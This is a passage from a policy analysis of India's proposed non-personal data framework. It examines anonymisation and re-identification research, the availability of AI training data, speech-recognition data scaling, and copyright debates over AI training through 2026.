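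d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) obtained a milder result in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. They chose 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources and tried to find their searches in the dataset. Google staff checked the suspected matches. The team correctly matched 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people, at an average cost of €105 each. This was below the 0.47% threshold the team had set in advance for an insignificant risk, although one region exceeded it.

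The results are compatible because Sánchez and colleagues looked for anyone who was easy to identify, while d'Entremont and colleagues measured how many chosen people they could find. The latter also did not systematically exploit the undetected names and addresses that the other team had used. Alphabet paid for both studies and had an interest in showing that the Commission's measures were too weak. It had proposed stricter anonymisation based on *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. The Commission rejected the proposal because it would have made the data less useful to competitors.

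That dispute shows why CIS's economic and privacy objections are connected. Rare searches are valuable to a search engine that has few examples of its own, but they are also more likely to identify someone. An Indian trustee could face the same choice over whether to share records of unusual medical treatments or journeys. It could not simply copy the European Commission's draft measures. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, told the Commission in May 2026 that those measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

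### Re-identification with language models

Language models have made some kinds of re-identification much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave summaries of the users' posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people and wrongly identified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, though the researchers could not be certain of those matches.

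These people had written at length about themselves, and the Hacker News users had not tried to hide who they were. A table of trips or medical results would give an agent much less to work with. Success on a few hundred people may also not carry over to a whole country. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) tried to address this problem in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, with a model that forecasts accuracy in larger populations. Still, Lermen and colleagues' results make it risky to assume that data is safe just because a skilled investigator would need many hours to find somebody in it.

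### Did the committee lower the standard for anonymisation?

CIS's main legal objection was that the committee seemed to require weaker anonymisation than the PDP Bill. Nair and colleagues repeated this almost word for word in 2021, but by then it was largely out of date because the committee's revised report had adopted the bill's definition. Anonymisation had to be irreversible and meet standards set by the planned Data Protection Authority, the regulator for personal data. CIS called the bill's test "zero-risk", but quoted only the irreversibility requirement and left out the regulator's role in deciding what that meant in practice.

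CIS had a stronger case in asking for clear rules based on risk, including how long anonymisation must last. The committee required irreversible anonymisation, yet accepted that people could de-anonymise large collections of data, especially by combining datasets. The tests of Google's data show how much depends on the standard used. Sánchez and colleagues thought anonymisation had to rule out any certain identification, while d'Entremont and colleagues accepted a small measured risk. The committee left a future regulator to choose between such approaches, but the government then withdrew the bill that would have created the regulator.

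The committee recommended differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. According to the committee's appendix, this technique is meant for statistics about groups. It would suit a daily total of taxi trips better than individual trip records, but the committee also allowed trustees to request selected fields from those records.

Nair and colleagues pointed out that one of the committee's examples of non-personal data included location data that a mobile operator might collect to check whether individuals were obeying quarantine rules. They feared that sharing this data with businesses or the public would encourage people to spy on their neighbours. Data that shows whether a particular person stayed at home is personal, so the committee should have left it to the PDP Bill.

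CIS had earlier complained that companies would not have to tell people how they would use anonymised data. The committee's switch from consent to notice and an opt-out only partly addresses this complaint, because people would now have to act to protect themselves.

### Two regulators and no clear boundary

In both submissions, CIS asked which regulator would deal with re-identification and suggested the Data Protection Authority. The committee partly agreed, since re-identified data would again fall under the PDP Bill.

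But the committee also gave the Non-Personal Data Authority the task of addressing re-identification, and asked the two regulators to work in harmony. Suppose an insurer using the proposed obesity dataset secretly matches some records to named employees. The data would still count as non-personal until somebody discovered the match, and by then other organisations might have copies. The committee did not say which regulator would investigate a suspected match, or which would decide whether re-identification had taken place.

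The committee also wanted to protect organisations from liability for weaknesses in their data if they fixed them quickly and followed set standards. Organisations could demonstrate this through self-audited annual reports. This might encourage companies to admit mistakes, but it does not help people whose records have already spread. The committee never answered CIS's question about whether the Authority could impose penalties. CIS's objection about the overlap between regulators therefore still applies, and it is more serious than its objection to the definition of anonymisation.

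### Health data as a pilot

These weaknesses matter most for the health data pilot that the first report proposed. Health data is sensitive, and Rathi and colleagues worried that the pandemic had made much more of it available to misuse or sell illegally. Rocher and colleagues recall that the Australian health department published supposedly anonymous medical records for 10% of the population in 2016, and that researchers re-identified people in them six weeks later. The Indian scheme would have limited access to registered organisations, which is safer than letting anyone download the records.

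The committee did not repeat the pilot proposal in its revised report, but it listed health first among possible areas for high-value datasets. It also proposed that health data keep the sensitivity of the original personal records, but only for rules on where organisations could store it.

CIS's call to abandon compulsory sharing altogether was probably too broad, because some data useful for health research does not come from patients. For a cancer dataset, the committee suggested asking mobile phone companies for the location and radiation strength of their towers. Sharing the body mass index of staff in a company wellness programme is much riskier, since in a small firm a colleague could easily work out whose figure is whose. A pilot could have started with measurements of places and equipment, and left out patients' and employees' records until a regulator had set and tested a standard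 for anonymising them.

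## What the framework offered AI developers

The committee based its case for sharing data partly on AI. In an appendix to MeitY's revised report, it argued that machine learning needs large datasets to make accurate predictions, and that companies create value by cleaning and organising data and training AI systems on it. It added that the dominant platforms had been among the first to adopt AI.

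The committee cited ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled images, to show how much data AI needs. ImageNet is an odd example for an argument about incumbents, because it is public and its creators built it without a law forcing companies to share data. It does show how much labour labelling takes, and a developer who received somebody else's raw data would still need labels.

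### Where the speech-recognition figure came from

As its main evidence that incumbents have an advantage, the committee claimed that five times as much recorded speech cuts the word error rate (the share of words that software gets wrong) by 10% or more. It added that a gain of this size used to take a generation of research.

The committee cited only one paper for this, *A big data approach to acoustic model training corpus selection*, by Kapralova, Alex and colleagues at Google (2014). The team took speech logged by Google's recogniser, ran it through a more accurate recogniser that was too slow for live use, and treated the new transcripts as correct. They then used confidence scores and other rules to choose the best examples. From about thirty years of audio per language, they selected up to 15,000 hours, less than 6% of the total.

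Systems trained this way made 10% fewer errors in Brazilian Portuguese, French, Italian and Russian, so a recogniser that used to get 20 words in 100 wrong would now get 18 wrong. According to the paper's abstract, this gain came from the method as a whole. The abstract has no separate figure for the effect of having five times as much data.

The study therefore supports a somewhat different argument about incumbents. Google could be so selective because it ran a popular service, and it already had a better recogniser to transcribe the recordings. A start-up with the same recordings would have needed a similar recogniser or human transcribers.

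The argument is also dated, because developers now often fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. It got 17% of characters wrong when trained on one hour of recordings, 3.3% with 50 hours and 1.9% with the complete dataset. In *Neyshekar* (2026), a study of Persian, increasing the data from 5 hours to about 92 reduced the word error rate from 26.3% to 14.5%, although the researchers did only one training run at each size.

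More data helps much less when a developer already has a lot. For *OLMoASR* (2025), researchers trained a small English model on amounts of speech ranging from 50,000 to a million hours. This twentyfold increase improved the word error rate by only 2.1% on short recordings and 0.6% on long ones. The researchers thought a larger model or better-selected data might have led to larger gains.

Shared recordings would be most useful for languages in which developers have only a few hours of speech. But the large platforms may not have much data in those languages either, so a duty to share might yield little.

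### The Meitei dataset

As one example, the committee suggested in a single line that the state government of Manipur could be trustee of a dataset on Meitei, the state's main language. It did not describe the data or mention AI there. Elsewhere, it proposed that researchers and government agencies use shared data to build services, such as translation between Indian languages, that private organisations could also use.

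If a state government had collected particular data fields from broadcasters, publishers and phone companies, a start-up that wanted to build a speech recogniser for Meitei, for example, could apply to use them. The committee wanted all sharing to go through software interfaces that log each request, which would let the state see what the start-up had taken.

The committee did not work through this case, but its rules on how much detail custodians must supply suggest the following results:

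| Material in Meitei | Could the start-up get it? |
|---|---|
| Word counts from a publisher's archive | Yes, as aggregates |
| Sentences and their translations, without personal details | Yes, as selected fields, if copyright allows |
| A company's complete collection of text | No |
| Recordings of speakers who can be identified | No, because these are personal data |
| Transcripts made by a private company's software | Probably not, if they count as inferred data |
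| Transcripts made by a public university's software | Probably yes |

In the 2014 study, machine-generated transcripts made Google's recordings useful for training. If such transcripts count as inferred data, the start-up could not demand them from the companies with the best speech software.

The trade secret exemption could restrict access further. The committee accepted that a secret compilation of data may be a trade secret even when the raw facts in it are not. A company could argue that its carefully selected training set qualifies. The committee did not explain how the Authority should judge such a claim, or whether the claim would still hold if a request covered only a few fields.

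### Most training data is mixed

A larger obstacle is that, by the committee's own description, much AI training data would be outside the sharing scheme until somebody separated its personal and non-personal parts or anonymised it. The committee said that a training set contains inputs and expected results, and that these are "typically mixed data sets". One of its examples was a fashion dataset that records clothing purchases and who made them. The committee left such datasets to the PDP Bill wherever their personal and non-personal parts were inextricably linked.

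Some kinds of data are harder to anonymise than others. The committee mentioned training data for self-driving vehicles, which would include data on Indian roads. A company could supply the position of lanes and junctions without any personal data, and could blur faces and number plates in its images. An online shop could delete its customers' names, but a system that recommends clothes has to learn which items the same person bought, and a long purchase history may be enough to re-identify someone. Speech is harder still because a recording of someone's words also includes their voice.

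In the first submission, Rathi and colleagues noted that the committee had described the EU's rule for mixed datasets without saying whether India would adopt it. The revised report adopted a similar rule but did not specify who would decide whether a dataset's personal and non-personal data could be separated.

This gap matters because, as Mishra and Agarwal point out, most companies that collect mixed datasets have little incentive to separate them. The committee's scheme would have given them a reason to keep the data mixed, since mixed data would not have to be shared. Mishra and Agarwal also warn that linguistic data which looks anonymous to an ordinary reader may allow a government or a large company to identify individuals, or at least their groups. The trustee in the Meitei example is a government.

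CIS asked its question to find out how the two proposed regulators would divide their work. It did not connect mixed datasets to AI training or discuss the speech-recognition figure or the Meitei dataset. Those connections are inferences from the committee's text.

The framework would still have made plenty of data available for some kinds of AI. Soil measurements, rainfall records, road conditions and readings from public infrastructure need not concern any identifiable person, and custodians could supply selected fields from them. A company predicting crop yields or traffic would have gained much more than one building a voice assistant or a shopping recommender.

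### CIS's argument about copyright

CIS made its one explicit argument about AI training at the end of the second submission. Nair and colleagues wrote that many AI techniques involve learning, which requires a technical reproduction of the data. A developer normally has to copy a photograph or an article before a model can learn from it, and copyright law generally requires permission for copying. CIS said many countries' laws make exceptions for this kind of copying, especially for non-commercial research. It asked the committee to support such uses in research and to go further by supporting commercial use without permission.

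CIS thought that copyright exceptions suited the committee's aim of increasing innovation and data sharing, but the committee had not considered them. The committee's legal analysis concerned copyright in databases. Indian law protects a database as a literary work if someone has used skill and creativity to compile or organise it, but copyright does not protect the raw facts. The committee reasoned that custodians would supply only a few preset fields from a database, and that extracting these would not infringe the copyright in the database's design.

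Nair and colleagues objected that the contents of a field may have their own copyright. The committee's examples of non-personal data included photographs and videos that private parties had taken of public activity. Suppose a company's database of street photographs has fields for the time, place and image. Extracting the times and places copies only facts, but extracting the images copies the photographs themselves, however simple the database's design. The committee's argument does not address this, so CIS's objection is sound. The same problem would arise with newspaper articles, songs or broadcasts in the Meitei dataset.

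An exception could solve this problem, but it would not replace the duty to share data in the committee's scheme. Copyright exceptions let people copy works they can already access, while a duty to share makes a custodian hand over data that others cannot reach. A developer needs only permission to copy articles that a Meitei newspaper publishes openly online, but would also need access to old recordings that a broadcaster keeps in a private archive. A developer who received those recordings from a trustee might still need an exception or a licence to train on them.

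CIS was more generous to AI developers on copying than on access, since it doubted the value of compulsory sharing. Its request also conflicts somewhat with its complaint about data appropriation. A broad exception for commercial training would let companies profit from other people's creative works in much the same way, and the largest AI companies could use it as freely as a start-up. CIS did not propose any payment or other condition that would prevent this.

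### From compulsory sharing to voluntary platforms

The government did not turn the Gopalakrishnan committee's scheme into law. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended that the PDP Bill also cover non-personal data, although the Gopalakrishnan committee had asked Parliament to keep non-personal data out of the bill. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Its replacement, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, covers only personal data. The act applies to personal data in AI training sets but gives developers no right to demand non-personal data.

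India's IT ministry published a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy in May 2022. The draft proposed a new office to set standards for non-personal data and a platform through which start-ups and researchers could use datasets, mainly from government departments. It encouraged private companies to contribute data but did not require them to. In March 2025 the government launched AIKosh, a platform for datasets and AI models, as part of its IndiaAI Mission.

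These plans kept the committee's goal of giving Indian developers more data but dropped its most disputed method, which was compelling companies to supply it. A start-up can look for a Meitei dataset on AIKosh, but the platform gives the government of Manipur no power to make a phone company provide one. In January 2026, Mishra and Agarwal described India's approach to non-personal data as largely a work in progress, based on government policies rather than binding law. They counted the national sharing platforms among its innovations but thought the role of data intermediaries remained unclear and privacy protection was insufficient.

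### The proposal for a paid training licence

In December 2025, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which had had a seat on Gopalakrishnan's committee, published the first part of a working paper on generative AI and copyright. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains that the working paper's committee rejected a free exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works. The committee also rejected voluntary licensing and proposed a single mandatory licence covering all developers, which brought compulsion back, this time in copyright policy.

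Under this licence, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and would pay royalties set under the law. Copyright owners could not withhold their works, according to comments on the proposal by CCIA (2026), a technology industry association. A non-profit body chosen by the government would have a central role.

The proposal covers permission to copy but not access. The Meitei broadcaster could not stop developers from training on programmes they had lawfully obtained, but it would not have to open its archive to them. The licence would also pay copyright owners, whereas Gopalakrishnan's committee wanted whole communities to benefit from data about them. A Meitei novelist might earn royalties, but people whose ordinary conversations helped to train a model would probably receive nothing.

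The licence would give developers part of what CIS had requested in 2021, since they could train commercial models without asking each copyright owner for permission. But CIS had asked for an exception to copyright, and exceptions usually require no payment. Arul Scaria, whose 2019 article on text and data mining CIS had cited in support, analysed the new proposal in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026).

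Other organisations objected to making the licence compulsory. The digital rights group SFLC.in complained in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that creators could not opt out, and that the licence did not account for free software and open licences, some of which allow reuse only if people share the results on the same terms. The think tank Takshashila (2026) preferred an exception for publicly accessible material, with an opt-out for owners, and commercial agreements for proprietary datasets. This would give owners more control than the exception CIS had proposed, which had no opt-out.

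In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took a view closer to CIS's. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT's models on its articles, and Justice Amit Bansal refused its request for an injunction while the case continued. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge found that, on the facts so far, OpenAI's training appeared to be fair dealing, an existing exception in Indian copyright law. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

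The judge also reasoned that language models would not be economically viable if developers needed licences from many sources. That is a strong argument against separate negotiations with every publisher, but a weaker one against the DPIIT proposal, which would replace them with one licence. The ruling was provisional and left open the possibility that developers sometimes need a licence. Parliament could still change the law to require payment.

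It is not clear whether the government will pursue the licence. The first part of the working paper covered training data, and *Comments to the DPIIT on their GenAI* (Barooah, 2026) notes that the second was to cover the copyright and authorship of AI output. The government had said the second part would appear by February 2026, but in October *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared it.
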